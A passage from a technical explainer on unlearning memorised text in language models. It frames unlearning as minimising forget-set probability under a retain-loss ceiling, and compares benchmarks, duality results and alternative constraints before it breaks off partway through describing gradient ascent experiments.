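# Unlearning memorised text in language models by constrained minimisation: lowering the probability of forbidden text within a tolerance on retained data

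## What it means for a model to memorise text, and what unlearning should achieve

Unlearning memorised text means changing the weights of a language model so that it becomes very unlikely to generate certain passages from its training data, while its loss on other data rises by no more than a stated tolerance. As a formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x,y)\in F} p_\theta(y\mid x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L_R(\theta)\le L_R(\theta_0)+\varepsilon$$

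θ denotes the model's weights and θ₀ their values before unlearning. F is the forget set, the texts the model should stop reproducing. Each text is split into a prefix x and its original continuation y. R is the retain set, a sample of other data on which the model should keep its performance. The generation probability p(y | x) is the chance that the model produces exactly y when given x. The retain loss L_R is the model's average error on the retain set, and ε is the tolerance.

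### From token probabilities to the probability of a passage

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. The cross-entropy is the average of these losses over a text, measured in nats, and the retain loss is this average over the retain set. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average loss is the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

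To produce a passage, the model has to get every token right in turn, so the generation probability is a product:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})=e^{-nL}$$

where n is the number of tokens in y and L is the average loss on them. Because the length sits in the exponent, small differences per token become enormous differences per passage. For 50 tokens:

| Probability of each token | Loss per token (nats) | Perplexity | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts needed on average |
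|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.01 | 0.61 | fewer than 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.11 | 0.005 | about 190 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 2.00 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10¹⁵ |

The perplexity of 2 in the bottom row is very low for ordinary prose. A model with that score still predicts the passage extremely well, but it would practically never recite it. Unlearning can therefore stop recitation without making the model bad at predicting the forbidden text. Raising the loss from 0.01 to 0.69 nats per token is far more than enough, which gives some reason to hope that the retain loss can stay close to where it started.

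### When a text counts as memorised

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives the usual definition of memorisation. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix, produces the string under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

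This test gives a yes or no answer, and a no is unreliable. The test uses greedy decoding, but deployed models mostly sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, then second at the next position. Greedy decoding chose the other token and diverged from the passage, so the test classed the passage as not memorised. Given the correct token there, the model ranked every remaining correct token first, and sampling had a 16.2% chance of producing the full continuation.

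The generation probability avoids this problem and takes little compute. One run of the model over the prefix and the true continuation gives the probability of each token in the continuation, and multiplying these gives the generation probability, so there is no need to sample thousands of outputs. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability after a 50-token prefix is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a geometric average of 87.1% per token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that the opening few words were enough to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

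Any such cut-off is a convention, and it means little without the length of the passage. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.5% and counts as extracted under a 0.1% cut-off, while a 100-token passage has a probability of 0.0027% and does not. Cooper and colleagues chose 0.1% to avoid false positives in scientific work and accept that copyright policy may need a different threshold. The prefix matters as well. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tests whether the same passages stay extractable when the prefix is preceded by nothing, a related document or an unrelated one.

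### Why people ask for removal

Most unlearning requests concern privacy or copyright. A person may want private details removed from a model that can recite them, and an author may object to a model that can reproduce their book. But some memorisation is wanted. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* that factual statements and proper quotations are also memorised text, and that it can be hard to tell wanted memorisation from unwanted. Someone therefore has to choose which texts go in the forget set. Deleting those texts and retraining from scratch would solve the problem, but they consider it computationally impractical to do this every time a model regurgitates something.

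On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case over song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court treated the lyrics memorised inside the model as a reproduction, as well as the lyrics in its answers. If that is right, filtering a chatbot's output leaves the copy in place, and only changing the weights can remove it. The European Union's highest court has yet to settle the point. In its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November 2026 to treat the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The opinion does not bind the court.

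### Two goals under one word

People use "unlearning" for two aims. One is to make the text improbable. The other, more ambitious aim is to match a retrained model, meaning one trained from the start without the forget set. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, define unlearning in the second sense, as removing the influence of the forget set. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, do the same, even though the problem they solve has much the same form as the formula above. They write that perfect unlearning would eliminate all information related to the forget set, and that lowering the text's likelihood is not enough.

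The formula expresses only the goal of making the text improbable. It does not compare the model with a retrained one, and a low generation probability does not show that the two are similar. If unlearning lowers the probability of the first token in the 50-token passage from 0.99 to one in a million and leaves the other 49 at 0.99, the probability of the passage falls from 0.61 to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, far below the 0.1% cut-off. But a user who includes that first token in the prompt gets the other 49 with probability 0.61, because the passage is still in the weights. A model can also lose the exact wording but keep the facts, which it will then give in a paraphrase.

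Unlearning can also lower the probability of forbidden text too far. A model retrained without the text would give an unfamiliar passage a moderately low probability. If an unlearned model gives it a far lower one, ordinary training doesn't explain the difference, and an outsider can take this as a sign that the text was once in the data and that someone tried to remove it. A retrained model also doesn't always give forbidden text a low probability, since parts of it may be quoted in the retain set or be easy to guess.

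Whether it is enough to make the text improbable depends on the complaint. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the case of a patient whose record was used to train a model for diagnosing a disease. The mere fact that the record was in the training data associates the patient with the disease, so making its text improbable does not solve the problem. It may be enough for a novelist who objects to recitation, though even that is not certain in law. Cooper and colleagues note that a copy inside a model may matter to copyright even if nobody has a practical way to extract it. The Munich judgment, as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), describes lyrics as "reproducibly fixed in the models", which seems to tie the copy more closely to the possibility of retrieving it.

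### How TOFU and MUSE measure it

Unlearning can be checked by comparing the model with one retrained without the forget set, but retraining a large commercial model is impractical. Two benchmarks avoid this by introducing the forget set during fine-tuning, a short further round of training. Their designers took a base model that had never trained on the forget set and fine-tuned it on the forget and retain sets together. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the retain set alone. This is a sensible substitute for full retraining, but text seen in a few passes of fine-tuning may well be stored differently in the weights from text that recurred throughout the original training, so good results on these benchmarks may not carry over.

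Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The original experiments used Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Recent work often uses even smaller models. For example, Choi and colleagues mainly use a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters.

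Its scores are based on three measurements. The first is the probability of the correct answer, normalised for length by taking the geometric mean over its tokens, so a score of 0.9 on a 50-token answer means the model generates that answer with a probability of 0.5%. The second is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's greedily decoded answer. The third is the truth ratio, which divides the average normalised probability of several wrong answers by that of a paraphrase of the right one. It can therefore detect when a model has lost the exact wording but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to wrong ones.

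Model utility combines all three measures, each taken on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general world facts. It is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, each rescaled so that higher is better, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. Maini and colleagues wanted several measures because their results can conflict. A model may start to give wrong answers under greedy decoding while the probability of the right answer has not changed, which they call an illusion of forgetting.

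TOFU measures forget quality by comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. The score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test between the two models' truth ratios on the forget set. A high value means that the test detected no difference between the two distributions. This is weaker than showing that they are alike, particularly on the smallest forget set, which has only 40 questions. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached even the customary 0.05 on that set. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses the score, choosing its settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and model utility.

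MUSE uses real prose and is closer to the problem of recitation. Its News part uses LLaMA-2 7B and BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget and 1.6 million to retain. Its Books part uses ICLM-7B, whose original training data did not include the Harry Potter novels. The forget set is the novels, and the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about them. Shi and colleagues measure verbatim memorisation by giving the model the start of a passage and scoring the overlap (ROUGE again) between its continuation and the true one. They measure knowledge memorisation by scoring the model's answers to questions about the text in the same way. Utility is the knowledge score on the retain set.

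The privacy leakage score uses a membership test, which predicts from a model's token probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The score is the relative difference between the test's accuracy on the unlearned model and on the retrained one, so zero is ideal. A large negative score means that the forget set still looks like training data, while a large positive score means that the model gives it a suspiciously low probability. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that the test's results can vary considerably with the sample of texts, so small differences in the score should be given little weight.

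These are the scores before unlearning and for the retrained model, as Shi and colleagues report them:

| | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0 | 74.5 |

The retrained models do not score zero on verbatim memorisation, because any fluent continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one. A method that reaches zero has overshot the reference. The News results also show that a method can meet one of the two goals and miss the other. One method pairs a penalty on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It cut verbatim memorisation from 58.4 to 1.2, but its knowledge score was still 54.6, much nearer to the original model's than to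 the retrained model's, and its privacy leakage was 105.8. The model no longer reproduced the articles, but it could still answer questions about them, and the membership test could easily identify them.

TOFU and MUSE also measure utility differently from the retain loss in the formula. Of TOFU's nine utility numbers, only the answer probability on the retain set follows directly from that loss. MUSE checks the wording of answers and does not use the loss. A model can therefore keep its retain loss within the tolerance and still lose utility on both benchmarks.

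## Writing the problem as a minimisation with a constraint

The opening formula minimises the average generation probability of the forget set, but the same structure works with other measures of forgetting. Write G(θ) for the forget term, whichever function of the model's outputs on the forget set someone decides to push down, and c for the retain ceiling:

$$\min_{\theta}\ G(\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L_R(\theta)\le c,\qquad c=L_R(\theta_0)+\varepsilon$$

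Entesari and colleagues pose unlearning in this form. They set the ceiling on the retained-data loss at c = (1 + α)L_R(θ₀), where L_R(θ₀) is the starting loss and α > 0, so the tolerance is αL_R(θ₀). If the model starts at 2 nats per token, an α of 0.05 gives a tolerance of 0.1 nats, which lets perplexity rise by up to about 10.5%.

The retain loss needs only a ceiling because, as Entesari and colleagues point out, it is already low when unlearning begins, and keeping it there is enough to preserve the model's usefulness. Pushing it lower may overfit the model to the retain sample, and it interferes with forgetting. In *BLUR*, Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured this interference while removing the MUSE news articles from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They found that the gradients of the two losses, meaning the directions in weight space in which each loss rises fastest,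 mostly pointed against each other, so a step that improves one loss tends to worsen the other. With a ceiling, the retain loss affects training only when it gets too high.

### The Lagrangian and what its multiplier measures

The standard way to handle a constraint is to fold it into the objective with a multiplier λ, which may be zero or positive. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda)=G(\theta)+\lambda\,\bigl(L_R(\theta)-c\bigr)$$

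With the weights fixed, the maximum of this sum over λ ≥ 0 depends on the retain loss. If the retain loss is above the ceiling, the bracket is positive and the sum grows without limit as λ increases. If the retain loss is below the ceiling, the bracket is negative, so the sum is largest at λ = 0, where only the forget term remains. Minimising this maximum over the weights is therefore the same problem as minimising the forget term under the ceiling.

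Given mild regularity assumptions, a solution θ* comes with a multiplier λ* that meets four requirements, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions:

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| L_R(θ*) ≤ c | The retain loss is within the ceiling. |
| λ* ≥ 0 | The multiplier is never negative. |
| λ*(L_R(θ*) − c) = 0 | Either the retain loss is exactly at the ceiling or the multiplier is zero. |
| ∇G(θ*) + λ*∇L_R(θ*) = 0 | The two gradients cancel, so any small change that lowers the forget term raises the retain loss. |

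If the multiplier is zero, the last condition reduces to ∇G(θ*) = 0, so no small change in the parameters improves forgetting to first order. For a neural network, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the best model, because a merely local optimum also meets them.

The multiplier also has a practical meaning, which is the forgetting gained per unit of extra tolerance. Let V(ε) be the lowest forget term that any model reaches with tolerance ε. Suppose θ* also minimises the Lagrangian at λ*. By the third condition the Lagrangian there equals V(ε), so no model has a lower value of G(θ) + λ*(L_R(θ) − c). Now raise the tolerance to ε′. A model that uses all of it exceeds the old ceiling by ε′ − ε, and therefore

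$$V(\varepsilon')\ \ge\ V(\varepsilon)-\lambda^*(\varepsilon'-\varepsilon),\qquad\text{and where } V \text{ is smooth,}\quad \frac{dV}{d\varepsilon}=-\lambda^*$$

If the forget term is the log-probability of one passage and the multiplier is 50, raising the tolerance by 0.01 nats can lower the log-probability by at most 0.5, which cuts the passage's probability by at most 39%. If the multiplier is zero, the constraint does not bind, and raising the tolerance would gain nothing. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) interpret multipliers the same way in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, as a measure of how much relaxing a requirement could improve performance.

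### Why a fixed weight can miss the answer

Most unlearning methods use a weighted sum instead. They pick a weight w in advance and minimise

$$G(\theta)+w\,L_R(\theta)$$

The weighted sum differs from the Lagrangian at λ = w only by the constant wc, which does not affect which model is best. The two approaches therefore agree in one direction, from the weighted sum to the constrained problem. Suppose the best model for some weight has a retain rise of 0.07 nats. That model also solves the constrained problem with a tolerance of 0.07, because any model with a lower forget term and a retain rise no larger than 0.07 would have a lower weighted sum.

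The reverse is false, because the best model within a given tolerance may not be the best under any weight. Suppose only three models are available and the forget term is the log-probability of a single passage. Model A is the original, which recites the passage with probability 1.

| Model | Retain rise (nats) | Forget log-probability | Sum at w = 20 | Sum at w = 100 | Sum at w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
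| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | −4 | −2 | 6 | 16 |
| C | 0.2 | −20 | −16 | 0 | 20 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, C does too much damage and B forgets more than A, so the constrained problem selects B. Under a weighted sum, B beats A only if −4 + 0.1w is below 0, so the weight w must be below 40. B beats C only if −4 + 0.1w is below −20 + 0.2w, so w must be above 160. No weight meets both requirements. As the weight rises past 100, the choice switches from C to A, so someone tuning it would get either twice the damage the tolerance allows or no forgetting.

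On a graph of forget term against retain rise, the straight line from A to C passes through −10 at a rise of 0.1. B lies above that line, at −4. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that a weighted sum can reach only points on the lower convex envelope of the trade-off curve, which has the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the points. Models above the envelope, such as B, are out of reach. Checking whether the curve lies above the envelope near the chosen tolerance requires knowing the curve there, and so requires solving the constrained problem first.

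The failure also occurs with a continuous range of choices. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. But cos x + w sin x always has its minimum at an end of the interval, at π/2 for weights w below 1 and at 0 for weights above 1, so minimising it doesn't give arcsin ε even when w is the correct multiplier.

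Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs, because a weight's effect is known only after training. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to reach a target of 50% sparsity in a neural network. In another, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they had the multiplier adjusted automatically, the average reached the target for 15 of 20 step sizes taken from the same grid. They accept that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. Both problems are small and unrelated to unlearning, so they illustrate the difficulty but don't show how often it arises in language models.

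Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements, and concede that a penalty may suit a soft preference better. In unlearning, a tolerance of 0.1 nats on the retain loss is rarely non-negotiable, since few people would reject much better forgetting at 0.11. A court order to stop a model reciting a book is closer to the kind of requirement they mean, but it applies to forgetting. Their argument therefore supports using a constraint more clearly than it supports putting the constraint on the retain loss.

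### When the constrained and dual problems agree

To solve the constrained problem through its Lagrangian, algorithms reverse the order of play. They minimise over the weights for a given λ, and look for the λ that makes this minimum as high as possible:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \bigl[G(\theta)+\lambda(L_R(\theta)-c)\bigr]$$

This is the dual problem. Its value can never exceed the true answer V(ε), because the added term is zero or negative for any model within the ceiling. It can be lower, and the difference is the duality gap. For the three models and a tolerance of 0.1, the inner minimum is the smallest of −0.1λ, −4 and −20 + 0.1λ. This minimum is highest at λ = 100, where it equals −10. The true answer is −4, so the gap is 6 nats.

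The gap also causes problems for solvers. If an algorithm raises λ when the retain loss is above the tolerance and lowers it when the loss is below, λ would hover around 100 here, and the solution would swing between A and C without settling at B. Adjusting λ during training therefore does not necessarily fix the weakness of the weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues found that, on the cosine problem, the plain version of such an algorithm fails to converge but a damped version reaches the right answer.

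Entesari and colleagues give two conditions under which the gap is zero. The first is convexity, which requires the loss of a weighted average of any two models to be no higher than the same weighted average of their losses. The second is strict feasibility, which requires at least one model whose retain loss is strictly below the ceiling. Any positive tolerance ε guarantees the second condition, because training starts from the original model, whose retain loss L_R(θ₀) is below the ceiling of L_R(θ₀) + ε.

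This guarantee does not hold when the tolerance is exactly zero, as a problem with a single weight shows. Let the forget term be −θ and the rise in retain loss be θ², so that the original model, at θ = 0, has the lowest possible retain loss. With tolerance ε, the best choice is θ = √ε, the forget term is −√ε, and the multiplier is 1/(2√ε). As ε shrinks to zero, the multiplier grows without limit, and at zero no finite multiplier works. A well-trained language model is also near the minimum of its retain loss, so the first small amount of tolerance probably allows the most forgetting per unit of tolerance. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless holds the loss on part of the retained data exactly equal to its starting value, and its objective penalises improvement on those data as well as deterioration.

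Convexity is harder to guarantee, but it holds for an idealised model that is just a table, with one freely chosen probability for every complete response to every prompt. Averaging two such tables averages the probability of each passage, so generation probability is linear in the table and therefore convex. The retain loss is a negative logarithm, which is also convex. The constrained problem for a table and its dual therefore have the same optimal value whenever the tolerance is positive.

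But we hardly need the theorem for a table. Unless the same text appears in both sets, one could move all of the forbidden passage's probability to other responses to the same prompt without making any retained text less likely, so the ceiling would not bind and the multiplier would be zero. Forgetting conflicts with retention mainly because a real model uses the same weights for many texts, which the table leaves out.

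Minimising log-probability is not a convex problem, even for a table, because the logarithm is concave. An equal blend of A and C gives the passage a probability of about 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, while the average of their two log-probabilities is −10. This concavity causes the dent in the example. If the forget term is plain probability instead, the same models score 1 for A, 0.018 for B and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for C. At a rise of 0.1, the line from A to C now passes through 0.5, far above B, so any weight between about 0.18 and 9.8 selects B.

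With a neural network, the problem is not convex whichever of these terms one uses. The probability of a passage is a product of token probabilities, and a product of two variables is neither convex nor concave. Each token probability is also a complicated function of billions of weights. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the duality result may not strictly hold here, and rely on modern models being flexible enough to come close to the ideal case.

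Chamon and colleagues give this hope a firmer basis. They prove that the gap can be zero even for non-convex losses if the data are non-atomic, meaning that no single data point carries any probability of its own, and if the class of models is decomposable, meaning that one can use one model on some inputs and another model on the rest. The idea is that with finely divisible data, one can split the inputs between two models in any proportion and obtain any blend of their average losses, which fills in the dents. For an actual neural network, they bound the remaining gap by

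$$(1+\lambda)\,M\,\nu$$

where M limits how sharply the loss can change with the model's output, and ν measures how well the network can imitate blends of its own possible outputs. The λ here is the multiplier of a slightly altered problem. A more demanding constraint has a larger multiplier and so a weaker guarantee.

Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, use a similar argument for image generators that work by removing noise step by step. They show that there is no duality gap even when a constraint on log-likelihood makes the problem non-convex. Their proof relies on images varying continuously.

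Neither result transfers easily to memorised text. The proofs exclude single points that carry a lot of probability, and a passage that a model recites with probability 0.61 is such a point. Splitting the inputs could also close the gap in a useless way. With a large forget set, one could treat half the passages as A does and half as C does. The average log-probability would be −10, as the dual implies, but the model would still recite half the passages with certainty. The bound also assumes losses with a fixed maximum, which cross-entropy does not have, and computing it for a language model requires an estimate of ν.

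For language models, then, duality is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best model. Anyone can still measure the retain loss after training and check whether it is at or below the ceiling c.

### Which side to constrain

One can also put the constraint on forgetting, or minimise something else altogether. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, for instance, look for the smallest change to the weights that keeps a model away from forbidden concepts. The main proposals divide the roles as follows:

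| Work | What it minimises | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Entesari and colleagues | Forget term | Retain loss at or below a ceiling |
| Choi and colleagues | Retain loss | Loss on the forget set at or above a threshold |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Retain loss | Forget term at its minimum |
| Rezkellah and Dakhmouche | Size of the weight change | Internal activations at least a set distance from each forbidden concept |
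| Khalafi and colleagues | Divergence from the original model | Expected likelihood of forbidden material at or below a limit |

We can see how much the choice matters by adding a fourth model, D, to the example. Its forget log-probability is −21, slightly lower than C's, but its retain rise is 3 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 20 and makes the model more or less useless.

**A ceiling on retain loss** rules out D at any sensible tolerance, but it can select a model that still produces the passage. With a tolerance of 0.05, the answer is A, the original model, which satisfies the constraint perfectly and recites the passage every time. With a tolerance of 0.1, the answer is B, which still produces the passage 1.8% of the time, well above the 0.1% cut-off that Cooper and colleagues use for extraction.

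The ceiling also covers only the average over the retain set. Cheng and colleagues divide the retained data into examples closely related to the forget set and the rest, and constrain only the rest, because including the related examples makes the gradients conflict. Performance on the related examples then typically falls, and they need a second stage of training to restore it. A single ceiling on all the retained data may not prevent this drop, since a small group of related texts can get much worse while the average barely changes.

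**A threshold on forgetting** can be the constraint instead. Choi and colleagues minimise the retain loss subject to the average loss on the forget set reaching a threshold, on the principle "forget enough, but no more than necessary". For a 50-token passage, the 0.1% cut-off corresponds to a log-probability of −6.9, or an average loss of 0.138 nats per token. Of the four models, B no longer qualifies, and the solution is C, the least damaging one that forgets enough.

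Choi and colleagues criticise retain-side constraints because the pressure to forget never stops. While any tolerance remains, training keeps lowering the probability of a passage that is already improbable, and overshooting can itself reveal what someone tried to remove. In their formulation, the multiplier can fall to zero once the threshold is met, and training then reduces only the retain loss. They also count it as an advantage that the retain loss may end up lower than it began, since deleting data sometimes helps. Entesari and colleagues see this decrease as a risk of overfitting. Who is right probably depends on how well the retain set represents everything else the model has to do.

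The threshold does not limit damage, so if D were the only model to reach it, D would be the answer. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that the right threshold may vary with the dataset, model size and metric.

A model can also meet a threshold on average loss while still reciting some of the forget set. For example, if half of a set of 50-token passages have a loss of 0.01 nats per token and half have a loss of 1, the average is about 0.5. That is well above the threshold of 0.138, but the model still recites each low-loss passage with probability 0.61. The average generation probability would reveal the problem, because it would be about 0.30. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in classifiers. When they kept the average loss on the forget set steady while repairing related data, accuracy on the forget set rose, because the loss on some forgotten examples fell almost to zero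 while the loss on others rose to compensate.

Another remedy is a separate constraint for each text. Khalafi and colleagues did this to remove three memorised photographs from an image generator. Their algorithm gave larger multipliers to the photographs that were harder to remove. For the same degree of forgetting, the model changed less than it did with equal weights. With thousands of passages, however, the algorithm would have less data for setting each multiplier.

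**Forgetting first** is a stricter version of the same priority. Reisizadeh and colleagues minimise the forget term, and then choose among the minimisers the model with the lowest retain loss:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ L_R(\theta),\qquad \Theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ G(\theta)$$

They argue that people usually ask for unlearning because of a legal or ethical duty, so incomplete removal is unacceptable and retention should get whatever capacity is left. They also tracked a weighted sum during training and found that its steps kept switching between favouring forgetting and retention. They remark that putting retention first worked less well on the datasets they tried, but they do not pursue that version.

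The premise is reasonable for many requests, but it doesn't justify pushing the passage's probability to its minimum. A duty to remove a passage only requires making it improbable enough, which a threshold can express. Putting forgetting first permits any amount of damage to retained data for a trivial gain in forgetting. Among the four models, it selects D, which lowers the log-probability from −20 to −21 but raises retain loss by 2.8 nats.

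The minimum may not exist. The softmax, which turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities, never outputs exactly zero, so some model can always make a passage slightly less probable. Log-probability has no lower limit. In practice, the length of training and the step size then determine how much the model forgets, and nobody has specified a target level.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' mathematical argument against the weighted sum is also weaker than it looks. Their toy problem has the forget loss |θ − 1| + |θ + 1|, which is at its minimum for every θ from −1 to 1, and the retain loss (θ − 2)². Forgetting first gives θ = 1. The weighted sum also gives θ = 1 for any weight of 1 or more on the forget loss, although they say it is not equivalent. A smooth forget loss such as θ² would support their point better. Forgetting first would then give θ = 0, while a weight w on the forget loss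 would give θ = 2/(1 + w), which approaches 0 as w grows but never reaches it.

The smooth case also shows a problem with the paper's optimality conditions, which require both ∇L_R + ζ∇G = 0, with ζ a multiplier, and ∇G = 0. Together these imply that the gradient of the retain loss is also zero. At the correct answer of θ = 0 that gradient is −4, so no finite multiplier satisfies the conditions. This is the same zero-tolerance problem as before, but on the forgetting side. Allowing a small margin above the minimum would remove it and turn the formulation into one with a threshold.

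**Minimising the change to the model** needs no retain set. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche minimise the squared size of the change to a layer's weights while keeping the layer's output on a given prompt at least a set distance from the numerical representation of each forbidden concept. If the output is already far enough away, the weights stay as they are. The problem has a nearly closed-form solution. However, a small change in the weights can have a large effect on unrelated text, and this damage goes unmeasured. Keeping the output far from a concept also does not limit the probability of a particular passage.

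Khalafi and colleagues measure the change in the model's outputs instead. Their objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. They call the original distribution q, the new one p and the forbidden one q_u. With a limit on the expected likelihood of forbidden material, the problem over distributions is convex and the solution is

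$$p^*(x)\ \propto\ q(x)\,e^{-\lambda q_u(x)}$$

For a language model with one forbidden continuation, this means lowering that continuation's probability to its limit and multiplying the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. If the limit is 0.001 and the original probability is 0.61, every other continuation becomes 2.56 times as probable. This is an attractive target because it removes the passage without changing the relative odds of the other continuations.

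A real model's weights may not be able to reach the target. Khalafi and colleagues expect the mismatch to be large when the target requires sharp suppression or when forbidden and retained material are closely entangled. Removing one exact passage while preserving ordinary prose in the same style is likely to involve both. Their formulation also does not cap the total change, so a strict enough limit can still badly damage the model.

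The choice of constraint should depend on which failure is unacceptable. If a provider cannot release a model that has lost general ability, it should cap the retain loss and then check how much the model has forgotten. If it cannot release a model that recites the text, it should set a threshold on forgetting and then check the damage to general ability. It can also impose both constraints. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a required log-probability of −6.9, none of the four models qualifies, so the provider must accept more damage, accept more recitation or find another way to remove the passage.

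## Gradient ascent: pushing the probability down without a limit

Gradient ascent is ordinary training on the forget set with the sign of every update reversed. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed it as a way to make a language model forget specific passages, and many later methods build on it. Training would take the gradient of L_F, the loss on the forget set, and subtract a small multiple η of it from the weights. Ascent adds it:

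$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_F(\theta)$$

Gradient ascent uses −L_F as the forget term in the constrained problem and sets no ceiling on the retain loss. It doesn't need a retain set, which is much of its appeal.

Gradient ascent on the forget set does not retrace the path that training took, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out. Each training step used the gradient at the weights of that moment, and thousands of later steps built on the result. Ascent climbs the loss from the final weights, so it does not undo the training, though people often describe it that way.

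### The push on one token

Write z_j for the logit of token j, the raw score that the model gives it before the softmax. For the forbidden token y,

$$-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_k e^{z_k},\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y}=-(1-p_y),\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j}=p_j\ \ (j\neq y)$$

Ascent therefore lowers the forbidden token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y. In ordinary training, this factor shrinks to zero as the model learns to predict the token, so the updates get smaller. Under ascent, the factor grows as the token becomes less likely, so the push is strongest when there is little probability left to remove. The factor is 0.01 when the token has probability 0.99, 0.5 when it has probability 0.5, and practically 1 when it has probability one in a million.

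This also distributes the push badly within a passage. In the earlier example of a 50-token passage, the first token's probability has fallen to one in a million while the other 49 are still at 0.99. The push on the first token is about 1 and the pushes on the other 49 add up to 0.49, so two thirds of the total goes to a token the model has already stopped producing.

The other half of the gradient determines where the lost probability goes. Each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely alternative's logit rises most. Suppose the forbidden token has probability 0.01 and three alternatives have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09. One step of size 1 on the logits changes these probabilities to 0.002, 0.68, 0.25 and 0.06, so only the most likely alternative gains probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated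 DPO* (2026) notes that it also appears in simple logistic regression with several classes, so it comes from the softmax and not from anything peculiar to language models.

### The original experiment

Jang and colleagues used three GPT-Neo models. They took 200-token passages of the models' training data from a public collection of 15,000 passages that are fairly easy to extract. In the main experiment they removed 32 passages at once, and repeated this for five random draws. Each batch contained all 32 passages, so each pass through them was a single update.

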